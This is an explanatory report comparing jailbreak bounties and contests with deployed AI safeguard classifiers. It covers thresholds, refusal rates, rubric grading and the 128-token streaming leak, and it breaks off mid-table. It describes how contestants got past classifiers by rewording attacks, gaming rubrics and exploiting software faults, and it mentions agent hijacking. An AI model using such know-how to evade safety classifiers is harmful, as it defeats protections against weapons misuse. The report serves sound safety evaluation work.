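# Safeguard classifiers in public jailbreak challenges and in deployed AI products: comparing the test conditions

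## How safeguard classifiers and public jailbreak challenges work

A safeguard classifier is a small AI system that scores users' requests to a larger AI model and the model's answers, and blocks those that look dangerous. It may be a separate model or just a probe, which is a short calculation on the numbers the larger model produces internally as it writes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both use such classifiers to keep their models from helping anyone make biological weapons. Anthropic's classifiers also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (the four types are abbreviated as CBRN).

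Large models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but people get around this training with jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to answer what it would otherwise decline. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a public summary of the company's first work on the method, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts worked on Claude without classifiers, and 4.4% worked with them. The set included many of the strongest known attacks, so 86% is a poor guide to how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

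Testing with a fixed set of prompts also cannot show what new attacks a determined person would devise. Developers therefore hold public jailbreak challenges, or bug bounties, in which they pay outsiders to break the defences. Strictly, the results apply only to the system the contestants attacked, and the product may have a different classifier or the same one at a looser setting.

### One request, from prompt to answer

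*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the full paper behind Anthropic's summary, describes a Claude model with two classifiers around it, one for the prompt and one for the answer. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and scores it for harm. If the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the request and the user gets no answer from that model.

In current products, the prompt that classifiers check includes more than the user's last message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models, also check files, web search results, connected services and the product's stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

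If the prompt passes, the model starts to write. It produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the product shows them as they come. The output classifier has to keep pace with this stream. After each token it estimates

*p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ),

the probability that the complete answer will be harmful (*y* = 1), given only the first *k* tokens. The first time this estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the stream.

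The product cannot take back words already on the user's screen or reverse a decision to stop. The highest score anywhere in the answer determines whether it is stopped, so one brief spike ends an otherwise harmless answer. Sharma and colleagues accounted for this in training by first correcting the classifier's estimate at each token separately, then gradually shifting to correcting the running maximum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) dealt with spikes more directly in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up paper. They trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, and in use they replaced that average with a moving one that needs less computation, so a single odd token no longer stops an answer.

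A streaming classifier can also flag an answer correctly but too late, after the user has already received harmful content. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. When the output classifier had flagged an answer, they cut it off at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. A language model acting as judge found harmful content in 117 of the shortened answers, or 1.17% of all the attempts. In the team's first bounty, a programming error also let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one contestant's report looked like a complete success until the team traced it to that error.

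The two-classifier design has a gap, because some answers look innocent until one sees the question. Cunningham and colleagues closed much of it with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. Their final system is a cascade, in which a cheap first stage checks everything and a costlier second stage sees only the suspicious cases. A probe on the guarded model scores every exchange as the model writes. When the probe's score passes a first threshold, a separate classifier, which the team trained from a small Claude model, scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

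final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both are raw scores, before conversion to a probability. Only the combined score can lead to a block. Crossing the first threshold only triggers a second check, so frequent false positives at the first stage are acceptable.

What the user sees after a block depends on the product. A developer who reaches Claude through Anthropic's programming interface gets a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "bio" or "cyber". According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the refusal can arrive before any output or partway through, and the developer should discard any partial output. A less capable model can instead take over the request, which is called fallback. The Claude apps do this by default, but developers have to turn it on. In the apps, biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 fall back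 to Claude Opus 5, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. A tester who doesn't check the label could mistake an answer from the weaker model for a jailbreak of the stronger one.

The guarded model can also refuse a request itself. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, such a refusal comes back as ordinary text, without the special stop reason. A tester who attributes every refusal to the classifier will overestimate its effectiveness.

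### Thresholds and errors

A classifier makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, which developers call over-refusal when it affects their users. A false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. The invented counts below are for 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
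| Harmless requests | 200 (false positives) | 99,700 | 99,900 |
| All requests | 290 | 99,710 | 100,000 |

The false-positive rate is 200 out of 99,900, about 0.2%. The false-negative rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier marks, is 290 out of 100,000, or 0.29%. Although the false-positive rate is low, 200 of the 290 blocks are mistakes because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones.

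Lowering the threshold makes a classifier miss fewer harmful requests but block more harmless ones. Suppose the same classifier at a lower threshold catches 97 of the 100 harmful requests and blocks 2,000 harmless ones. It now misses 3 harmful requests instead of 10, but it frustrates ten times as many users, and the flag rate rises to about 2.1%. A developer can therefore make almost any classifier look strong in a contest by lowering its threshold, if nobody checks how many harmless requests it blocks.

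Published results report flag rates more often than false-positive rates, in part because measuring a flag rate doesn't require judging who was asking and why. The share of all traffic that is harmless but blocked also cannot exceed the total share blocked. "Flag rate" can be ambiguous for a cascade, where a first-stage flag only sends the exchange to the next stage. Cunningham and colleagues use the term for the proportion of queries the whole system refuses. They measured it in a shadow deployment, where the classifier ran on live traffic and its decisions were logged but not enforced, so the rate counts queries that would have been refused.

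A false-negative rate, such as the 10% in the table, describes one batch of requests. It doesn't account for an attacker who rewords a failed request until a version works, then keeps that version.

### Training from written rules

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to permit and block. The chemical-weapons version that Sharma and colleagues published lists "explaining the properties of household chemicals" as harmless and "purifying restricted chemicals" as harmful. Similarly, Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* distinguishes college chemistry homework, which Claude should help with, from the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly.

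Developers turn the rules into training data in several steps. A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes sample requests for each category on both lists, and then sample answers. Another model filters out any refusals. The developers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they have a model invent further attacks. They then add a pool of ordinary harmless requests and train the classifier on the whole collection. Sharma and colleagues call the harmless list essential for limiting over-refusals, since a classifier whose chemistry examples are all forbidden has little basis for telling them apart from permitted ones.

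Changing the policy then means editing the list and retraining the classifier. Anthropic did this in August 2026 for Fable 5, which it had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic kept a safety margin, meaning that the classifier still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless.

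The constitution also determines what counts as an error. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 cover dual-use biology, such as virology and toxicology work that could serve medicine or a weapon. If the classifier blocks a virologist's honest question, the block is correct under those rules and doesn't count as a false positive. Two developers with different rules may therefore have the same false-positive rate but refuse quite different people.

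### A challenge from start to finish

In most of these contests, participants try to find a universal jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues define as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out highly detailed answers. They focus on the danger from non-experts, for whom a jailbreak that works on only one question is of limited use. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs usable help with most of them and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

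Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic accepted a strategy that the contestant could adapt from question to question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required a single prompt that would get answers to all five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. This is harder, so "no universal jailbreak found" is a weaker claim under OpenAI's rules than under Anthropic's, other things equal.

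The developer begins by choosing the target questions. Sharma and colleagues used ten on CBRN topics, worded so that the questions themselves revealed nothing dangerous. The choice of questions affects the outcome considerably. In their bounty, participants got past the safeguards on the hardest question in four reports and on the easiest in more than thirty.

Challenges also differ in who may enter. For that bounty, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and invited 405 people from 800 applications. About 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. A week-long demonstration in February 2025 was open to anyone. OpenAI (2026) runs its biology bounty as a private programme, for which researchers apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the GPT-5.5 round, the agreement covered prompts, answers and findings,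 so outsiders depend on what OpenAI chooses to publish.

Contestants try to jailbreak the guarded model, usually over weeks, and submit the answers they obtain. The developer then decides whether each answer is detailed enough to matter. Anthropic does this with rubric grading. A helpful-only model first answers each target question without safeguards. A language model uses those answers to write a rubric, which lists the key details a useful answer would contain. Another model counts how many of these details the contestant's answer includes and compares the count with the unguarded model's average. The passing threshold in Anthropic's bounties is half that average. For example, if a rubric has 12 details and the unguarded model includes 9 on average, the threshold is 4.5, so an answer with five details passes and one with four fails.

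Cunningham and colleagues kept the halfway threshold and used eight questions. They also introduced a grade below full success, "high-risk vulnerability", for attacks that meet the threshold on more than five of the eight. Participants can therefore find serious vulnerabilities even if no one finds a universal jailbreak.

Rubrics measure jailbreak success only roughly. Long, rambling answers score points through volume alone, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that their contestants had mostly exploited the grading instead of beating the classifiers. They also found that the rubrics did not reliably separate textbook knowledge from instructions someone could act on. Automatic graders can give too little credit as well. In the 2025 demonstration, the grader, itself a Claude model, refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimated that a rerun would have changed the outcome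 for 0.26% of them.

Anthropic's first bounty offered up to $15,000 per report, in proportion to the questions answered, and paid out $95,000 in all. Later rounds offered up to $35,000, with more for universal attacks than for narrow ones and a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model would give. OpenAI pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. These terms affect what people look for. In Anthropic's first bounty, an answer qualified for payment with half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that contestants might have found stronger attacks if they had had a reason to go further.

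### Where a contest and a product can differ

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* invites attacks on deployed systems, and occasionally on classifiers the company hopes to launch. An earlier round, which the company announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, covered only classifiers it had not yet released to the public. Even a contest that tests a released classifier can differ from ordinary use in other ways. The table lists the conditions to compare.

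| Item | In a contest | In a product |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | The one model that contestants attack | Whichever model the customer selects, plus any fallback model |
| Classifier version | A prototype, a release candidate or the released version | The current version, which may reach some platforms later than others |
| Threshold | Can be strict, since few harmless requests pass through | Has to leave ordinary work possible |
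| Benign users | Few, as most participants are there to attack | The great majority |
| Cost limit | Computing costs for a short event | Computing costs on every request, for as long as the product runs |
| Account enforcement | Contestants have permission to attack | The developer can warn, slow down, investigate or ban |
| Feedback to attackers | May include grades, sample rubrics and a description of the system | A refusal or a change of model, with no grade for the answer |
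| Updates | The developer may freeze the classifiers for the whole event | The developer can retrain or patch at any time |

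## Identify which system was actually attacked

Before comparing thresholds or costs, a reader has to match each published number to one system. Developers improve their classifiers between tests and often keep the same name for every version, so a reader can easily pair one version's security result with another's refusal rate. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic published figures for four different systems, all under the name Constitutional Classifiers.

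### Anthropic's four systems

The refusal rates in this table are for ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.

| | Bounty prototype | Improved CBRN version | Chemical-weapons version | Public demo, 3–10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not stated |
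| Topics | CBRN weapons | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 405 people invited, 183 active | None directly; replayed bounty prompts | Software | Anyone; 339 people passed at least one question |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours, 113 reports | A 10% sample of the bounty prompts | 10,000 generated prompts | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Fewer successes than the prototype on the same prompts | Success rate down from 86% to 4.4% | Four entrants cleared all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
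| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | About 1.74% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Not published |
| Running cost | High, no figure | Lower than the prototype's, no figure | 23.7% extra | Not published |

The prototype was the target of a bug bounty that Anthropic announced in 2024, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, while developing its next generation of safeguards. Sharma and colleagues chose the prototype's design and thresholds for robustness. As a result, it would have refused 44% of ordinary requests to Claude, a rate they call impractically high.

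Some accounts of the bounty give 3,000 hours of attacks and others 4,720, but both figures describe the same event. The team divided its usage logs into equal time slots and counted those in which a participant sent at least one query. It chose the slot length so that the totals fitted the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and "over 3,000" is the low end of that range. If participants exaggerated their hours in the survey, all these estimates are too high.

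Of the 113 reports, the team set aside 28: 17 that were not applicable, nine that attacked the wrong domain and two that later submissions had replaced. Nine of the remaining reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the usual half-detail threshold. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six across all their reports. The bounty therefore produced no universal jailbreak, but some contestants obtained harmful information.

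For the improved CBRN version, the team rebuilt the classifiers on a smaller model and cut the refusal rate to about a twenty-fifth of the prototype's. They tested this version alongside other configurations by replaying a random tenth of the bounty prompts, so nobody attacked it directly. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% against Claude with its usual training, 0.5% against Claude with the prototype's two classifiers, and an even smaller share against the improved version. The success rate was low even without safeguards, probably because contestants had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers no longer matched what the graders were looking for.

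A replay shows whether old attacks still work. The contestants had shaped those attacks around the prototype's weaknesses, and people facing the new classifiers would have looked for new weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the results may therefore not be fully representative.

The chemical-weapons version used the same improved method with a narrower constitution, which had no instructions to block biological, radiological or nuclear content. This probably explains part of the drop from 1.74% to 0.38%. The two figures also measure different things. Sharma and colleagues describe 1.74% as a false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic, while 0.38% is the increase in refusals compared with Claude without classifiers.

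Software generated the attacks on this version by combining known techniques, including some that Anthropic's staff had found while testing earlier prototypes. No single technique got answers to all ten target questions, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers therefore also protect against universal jailbreaks. This is weaker evidence than a bounty provides, because the software did not adapt its attacks after a refusal, as a person would.

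Readers also can't compare the 4.4% success rate here with the 0.5% in the replay, because the baselines and pass marks differed. For the automated test, the team kept only prompts that worked on a model trained never to refuse, so the baseline was 86% instead of 14%. An answer in that test needed to cover only a quarter of the expected topics, including at least two harmful ones, whereas the replay required half the level of detail of an unguarded answer.

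### What is missing from the demo's results

The demo was the only one of Anthropic's early tests in which members of the public defeated the classifiers outright. According to Anthropic, nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four contestants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline because the contestant had to supply parts of one answer and change the approach considerably for some questions. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

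The count of 339 participants includes only people who passed at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried the demo, in more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours by Anthropic's estimate. The bounty's count of 183 active participants was filtered differently, so the two counts are not comparable.

HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the target as a "demo version" of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The topic and date suggest the demo used the chemical-weapons version or something close to it, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. Anthropic also does not appear to have published the demo's threshold or refusal rate, so the 0.38% figure cannot be assumed to apply to the demo.

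The result's meaning could depend heavily on the missing refusal rate. If the demo refused very few harmless requests, a classifier that customers would tolerate withstood attacks from thousands of people for five days. If it refused as many as the prototype did, people broke even a classifier too strict for practical use within a week.

It is also tempting to conclude that the prototype was stronger, because the bounty produced no universal jailbreak and the demo produced one. The numbers are too small for that. Suppose that contestants find a universal jailbreak once in every 3,700 hours on average, against either system, and that each hour of effort is equally likely to produce one. The chance of finding none in the bounty's 4,720 hours is then

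e^(−4,720 / 3,700) ≈ 0.28.

More than a quarter of such bounties would end without a universal jailbreak even if the prototype were no stronger than the demo. The actual comparison is even less certain because the questions, contestants and rules also differed.

### Joining one system's security to another's refusal rate

The prototype resisted human attackers and the chemical-weapons version had a low refusal rate, but none of the four systems demonstrated both. The usual mistake is to credit both results to one system.

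In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues report the bounty result for "an early classifier-guarded LLM" and the 0.38% figure for a different system with "enhanced classifiers". They conclude that defending against universal jailbreaks while keeping a product practical is "tractable". That conclusion requires a single system that does both, and the paper's evidence for such a system comes from replayed and automated attacks.

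Shorter accounts tend to omit this distinction. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* reports that the method cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% and that Anthropic tested it in a bounty of over 3,000 hours. Both statements are true of the method, but they refer to different classifiers.

In its 2026 summary of the newer classifiers, Anthropic also describes the first generation as if it were one system. It says the system cut jailbreak success to 4.4% and added 0.38% to refusals and 23.7% to computation, and that one universal jailbreak defeated it in a bug bounty. The three percentages are for the chemical-weapons version, which no bounty contestant attacked. The 2024 bounty produced no universal jailbreak, so the one in the summary most likely comes from the February 2025 demo.

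Out of 10,000 ordinary conversations, the prototype would refuse about 4,400 and the improved CBRN version about 174. The chemical-weapons version would add about 38 to Claude's own refusals. A reader who pairs the bounty result with the chemical-weapons version's figure understates the attacked system's refusals by a factor of more than 100.

A prototype that refused about 44% of traffic withstood about 4,720 hours of human attack. Later versions, which refused far less, did well against old and automated attacks.

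Percentages that compare two generations of classifiers need the same check. Anthropic reports that its 2026 system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original classifiers. That figure fits only if the starting point is the chemical-weapons version's 0.38%, since (0.38 − 0.05) / 0.38 ≈ 87%. From the prototype's 44%, the drop would be more than 99%. The 2026 figures also cover more than one pairing of classifiers and model. Anthropic measured the refusal rate on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its figure for added compute, about 1%, is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

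### The fault that let 128 tokens through

Even the right classifier at the right threshold protects users only if the surrounding software acts on its decisions. In the 2024 bounty, 128 tokens got through, which is roughly a hundred English words and enough to cover several details on a grading rubric.

Sharma and colleagues did not count the resulting report as a universal jailbreak, because the classifier had flagged the content correctly. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the leak counts fully in a judgement about a product, since the user receives the harmful text whichever component failed. The team concluded that developers should test both the classifiers and the infrastructure that runs them.

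Tests on stored answers would not have revealed this fault. The 1.17% rate of late blocks given earlier comes from such a test, which assumes that the stream stops at exactly the token where the score crosses the threshold. With a delay of up to 128 tokens, some of the answers that Sharma and colleagues counted as safe might have included harmful details, so the 1.17% is best read as the rate for a system whose software stops the stream without delay.

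The route contestants take to the model therefore also matters. In the bounty, they used Anthropic's programming interface (API) or the Workbench, a web page where developers try out prompts, but the 44% refusal rate is for traffic on Claude.ai. A chat site, an API and a coding tool may each have their own code for passing text to the classifier and stopping the stream, so a fault in one may not exist in the others. A contest that uses only the API doesn't test the chat site's code.

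An organiser can check for this kind of fault during a contest by logging, for each blocked answer, the token at which the classifier's score crossed the threshold and the last token the contestant received. If the second comes later, the text between them reached the contestant after the system had detected the problem.

### Anthropic's later bounties

Anthropic's bounties have moved closer to its products since then, but which system was attacked still depends on the date. The round that ran until 18 May 2025 tested an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 22 May, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme, in which they attacked the classifiers on the new Claude Opus 4. Results from the earlier round concern a different guarded model, which matters because the guarded model refuses some requests itself and its abilities limit how useful a successful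 jailbreak can be.

In the ongoing programme, Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a model alias, a separate name they send their requests to. According to the company, the alias reflects the model and classifiers live on its latest and most advanced model. That makes it much closer to the product than the 2024 prototype was. But the alias changes whenever the live model does, so a result without a date doesn't show which system was attacked. The target questions cover only biological threats, so a failure to find a jailbreak is no evidence about chemical threats.

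Participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need Anthropic's permission to describe a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Outsiders can therefore learn the results only if Anthropic publishes them or lets participants do so.

The same product name can cover different classifiers. Anthropic kept the name Fable 5 when it retrained that model's biology classifier, so a failed attack on the much stricter launch version is weak evidence about the retrained one. Fable 5 also has classifiers for other domains. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks they find in the model. Although the programme covers a released model, its results would be evidence about the cyber safeguards, not the biology classifier.

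### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has generally aimed its biology bounties at named models or products, but the application or interface contestants use to reach the model has varied.

| Round | Target | Released product? | Surface | Questions | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Yes | ChatGPT agent | Ten, biology and chemistry | None known |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Yes | A chat; OpenAI does not specify the app or the API | Ten, biology and chemistry | None known |
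| April to July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Named application | Codex Desktop, a coding tool | Five, biology | None known |
| From July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not stated | Not stated for GPT-5.6 | A fixed biology challenge | None known |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) both state that the company had already deployed the model being tested. Contestants therefore attacked the same model that customers were using, which avoids the main problem with Anthropic's prototype. Both announcements add that OpenAI was still strengthening the safeguards. The safeguards may therefore have changed during testing, and a careful report of either round would identify the version tested.

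OpenAI also doesn't explain how closely a contestant's access matched a customer's. Applicants for the 2025 rounds needed existing ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI gave those it accepted access to a separate bounty platform. Its announcements don't make clear whether contestants attacked the model through their ordinary accounts or that platform.

The wording of the task changed between the two rounds. In July, contestants had to find one prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions from a clean chat. In September, the target was GPT-5, and contestants also had to avoid triggering moderation. An attack that got every answer but triggered moderation could have won only in July, so the absence of a winner would mean something slightly different in each round.

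OpenAI restricted the GPT-5.5 contest to Codex Desktop. The same model may have different system instructions, tools and safeguards in ChatGPT or through the API. Results from Codex Desktop can be applied to those products only if OpenAI confirms that they run the same classifiers at the same settings, and the announcement does not cover this. OpenAI also dropped the chemistry questions from the 2026 round, so the results provide no direct evidence about chemical weapons.

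In July 2026, OpenAI turned the programme into an ongoing private one, which started with GPT-5.6 and will continue with later models. OpenAI promised to tell participating researchers about changes in scope but made no such promise to the public, so someone who hears of a result later may not be able to tell which model it concerned.

OpenAI does not appear to have published results for any of these rounds, and contestants in the 2025 rounds signed the same kind of non-disclosure agreement as those in the GPT-5.5 round. The public therefore cannot tell whether anyone won, so although OpenAI invited outsiders to attack its products, the bounties provide no public evidence that the safeguards held.

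### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a security company founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, runs contests that cover many developers' models at once. It publishes more than OpenAI does, but its contests are harder to connect to particular products.

Under the rules of one of its contests, Gray Swan hides the models' names and may disqualify anyone who tries to identify them. Hiding the names helps to keep the contest fair, since entrants cannot favour a familiar model, but it also means they cannot say afterwards which product failed. Contestants have to enter every message by hand on Gray Swan's own platform, so the contest does not test the chat window that customers use.

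The models in a challenge may not be released products. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises the Arena, its contest platform, as a place where developers evaluate models before releasing them. Andy Zou of Gray Swan also said in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that the contests include pre-release models. A developer can retrain such a model or add a classifier before launch, so a successful attack may exploit a weakness that customers never encounter. A developer can also loosen a strict pre-release classifier to reduce complaints, which may expose customers to weaknesses that the contest didn't reveal.

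Large totals can also include relatively few attempts on each target. In its first contest, in September and October 2024, Gray Swan counted 631 participants and 100,000 jailbreak attempts against 25 models, an average of 4,000 attempts per model. In Anthropic's February 2025 demo, the 339 successful participants alone had more than 300,000 chats with a single system. Attempts and chats are not quite the same unit, but the difference is large enough to show that a contest's total is a poor measure of how thoroughly people tested any one model.

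Some of the best-documented results concern a different kind of attack, agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools, write code or operate a computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a Gray Swan contest in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 hijacking attempts against 13 models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. A classifier that blocks weapons chemistry isn't designed to prevent hijacking, so the result doesn't measure how well such a classifier works. Succeeding once against each model is also much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

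Gray Swan's Visual Vulnerabilities Challenge, announced in March 2025, is more relevant. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists chemical, biological and cyber weapons among the challenge's topics, and contestants attacked the models with images. Even here, a result is evidence about a safeguard classifier only if the developer had one running on the version it supplied. Otherwise, contestants were testing the model's training to refuse.

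On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan announced a redesigned Arena and a $300,000 challenge with leading AI developers, its largest prize pool so far. To use the results as evidence about a product, a reader will need the name and version of each model, and the developer's confirmation that the contest used the same classifiers as the product.

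## Compare the thresholds

A developer can change a classifier's threshold without retraining it, so two contests can attack the same classifier and still test different defences. Anthropic set a strict (low) threshold for its 2024 prototype, so the contest result doesn't show how the classifier would have performed at a threshold customers would accept.

### A worked example

This example uses invented scores. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores for attacks follow the same curve with mean 3. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. For a threshold *t*,

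false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

detection rate = Φ(3 − *t*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The table gives the detection rate at four thresholds. In the last column, attackers have found a rewording that lowers their average score from 3 to 2.

| False-positive rate | Threshold | Attacks blocked | Attacks blocked after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
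| 44% | 0.15 | 99.8% | 97% |
| 1.74% | 2.11 | 81% | 46% |
| 0.38% | 2.67 | 63% | 25% |
| 0.05% | 3.29 | 39% | 10% |

The false-positive rates match refusal rates Anthropic has published for its prototype, its improved CBRN version, its chemical-weapons version and its 2026 system. The detection rates describe a single hypothetical classifier and are not estimates for those systems. This classifier misses about 0.2% of attacks at its strictest setting and about 60% at its loosest.

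Repeated attempts widen the gap. If every attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would get through about 2% of the time at the strictest setting and 99% of the time at the 0.38% setting. The true difference would be smaller because real attempts are not independent: rewordings of one request tend to get similar scores. But the calculation also leaves out what contestants learn from their failures.

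The last column is closer to what happens in a contest. The same rewording lowers detection by 3 percentage points for the strict classifier and by 38 points for the 0.38% classifier. Contestants facing the strict classifier might well discard the rewording because the system still blocks it almost every time, but it would be a serious attack against the looser one. The attacks that failed in a strict contest are therefore a poor guide to which attacks would fail against the product.

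A classifier can keep the detection rate of a strict setting at a looser one only if it gets better at separating attacks from harmless requests. In the example, keeping 99.8% detection at a 0.38% false-positive rate would require the average attack score to rise from 3 to about 5.5. At a 0.05% false-positive rate, the score would have to rise to about 6.1.

Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers do improve in this way. At fixed false-positive limits, larger classifiers and more training data generally raised detection. Adding examples from the constitution's harmless list raised detection by more than 40%. Their chemical-weapons classifier stopped about 95% of automated attacks, compared with 63% for the invented classifier at a similar refusal rate, so its scores for attacks and harmless requests must have been further apart than the example assumes. People searching for low-scoring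 attacks might have narrowed that gap.

If a developer's contest logs include the score of every blocked attempt, the developer can count how many would have passed at the product's threshold. It would then have to rerun those attempts, because the original block left no complete answer to grade. The count would still underestimate what contestants could do, since anyone who had got one answer through would have built on that success.

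### How developers choose a threshold

Sharma and colleagues had two thresholds to set for the chemical-weapons version, one for the input classifier and one for the output classifier. They tried combinations of the two and kept the pair that blocked the most attacks in their jailbreak collection without breaking any of these limits on harmless prompts:

- On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate of Claude alone.
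- On single-turn WildChat prompts, the whole system could have a false-positive rate of at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, the classifiers could add at most 5 points.

The limits apply to the whole system, so the two classifiers share one allowance. If the input classifier uses most of it, the output classifier needs a high threshold. The limits are maximums for test sets and don't predict results in the product.

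Sharma and colleagues appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same jailbreak collection they used to report the results. This inflates the detection rate, because the thresholds are fitted to those attacks. The effect is probably small here, since there were only two numbers to adjust and thousands of prompts, but a result from attacks that weren't used to set the thresholds would be more reliable.

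For their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler rule, setting the thresholds of their two-classifier system and their exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. For the two-stage cascade, they set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when running alone, and the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests. They don't say which limit they used for the final production-grade system.

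Classifiers with the same calibration can have different refusal rates in use. The two-classifier system and the exchange classifier both refused 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, respectively. The people in WildChat were talking to a different company's chatbot, and each Claude model has its own mix of users, so a calibration figure can't replace a measurement on the product's own traffic.

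In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted sum of false-positive and false-negative rates, rather than fixing a limit on false positives, and gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary requests. With a weighted sum, the developer decides how bad each kind of error is. A better classifier can then reduce both kinds, whereas under a fixed limit it catches more attacks but blocks as many harmless requests as before.

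The invented scores show how much the weight matters. If a percentage point of false positives counts *w* times as much as a point of missed attacks, the best threshold is

*t* = 1.5 + ln(*w*) / 3.

With *w* = 1, the classifier blocks 93% of attacks and 6.7% of harmless requests. These rates fall to 77% and 1.2% with *w* = 10, and to 49% and 0.12% with *w* = 100. Two developers with identical classifiers could choose different thresholds because they disagree about how much a frustrated customer matters. An organiser who cares only about the contest result could give false positives almost no weight.

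Kramár and colleagues also chose their threshold on short prompts and then tested it on other inputs, including long documents and conversations with several turns. Some existing probe designs raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and part of the paper covers designs that handle them better. A threshold that suits one kind of traffic can be too strict or too loose for another. Contest prompts can be a poor match for a product whose customers paste in whole reports or codebases.

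### The 2026 campaigns

Because Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems against human attackers, their paper is the best public source for comparing thresholds and security together. It also reports both a contest result and a low refusal rate for the same production-grade system, which the 2025 paper could not do. The table gives the paper's counts of high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that succeed on more than five of the eight questions. The 95% intervals are a separate calculation based on those counts.

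| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries (95% interval) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
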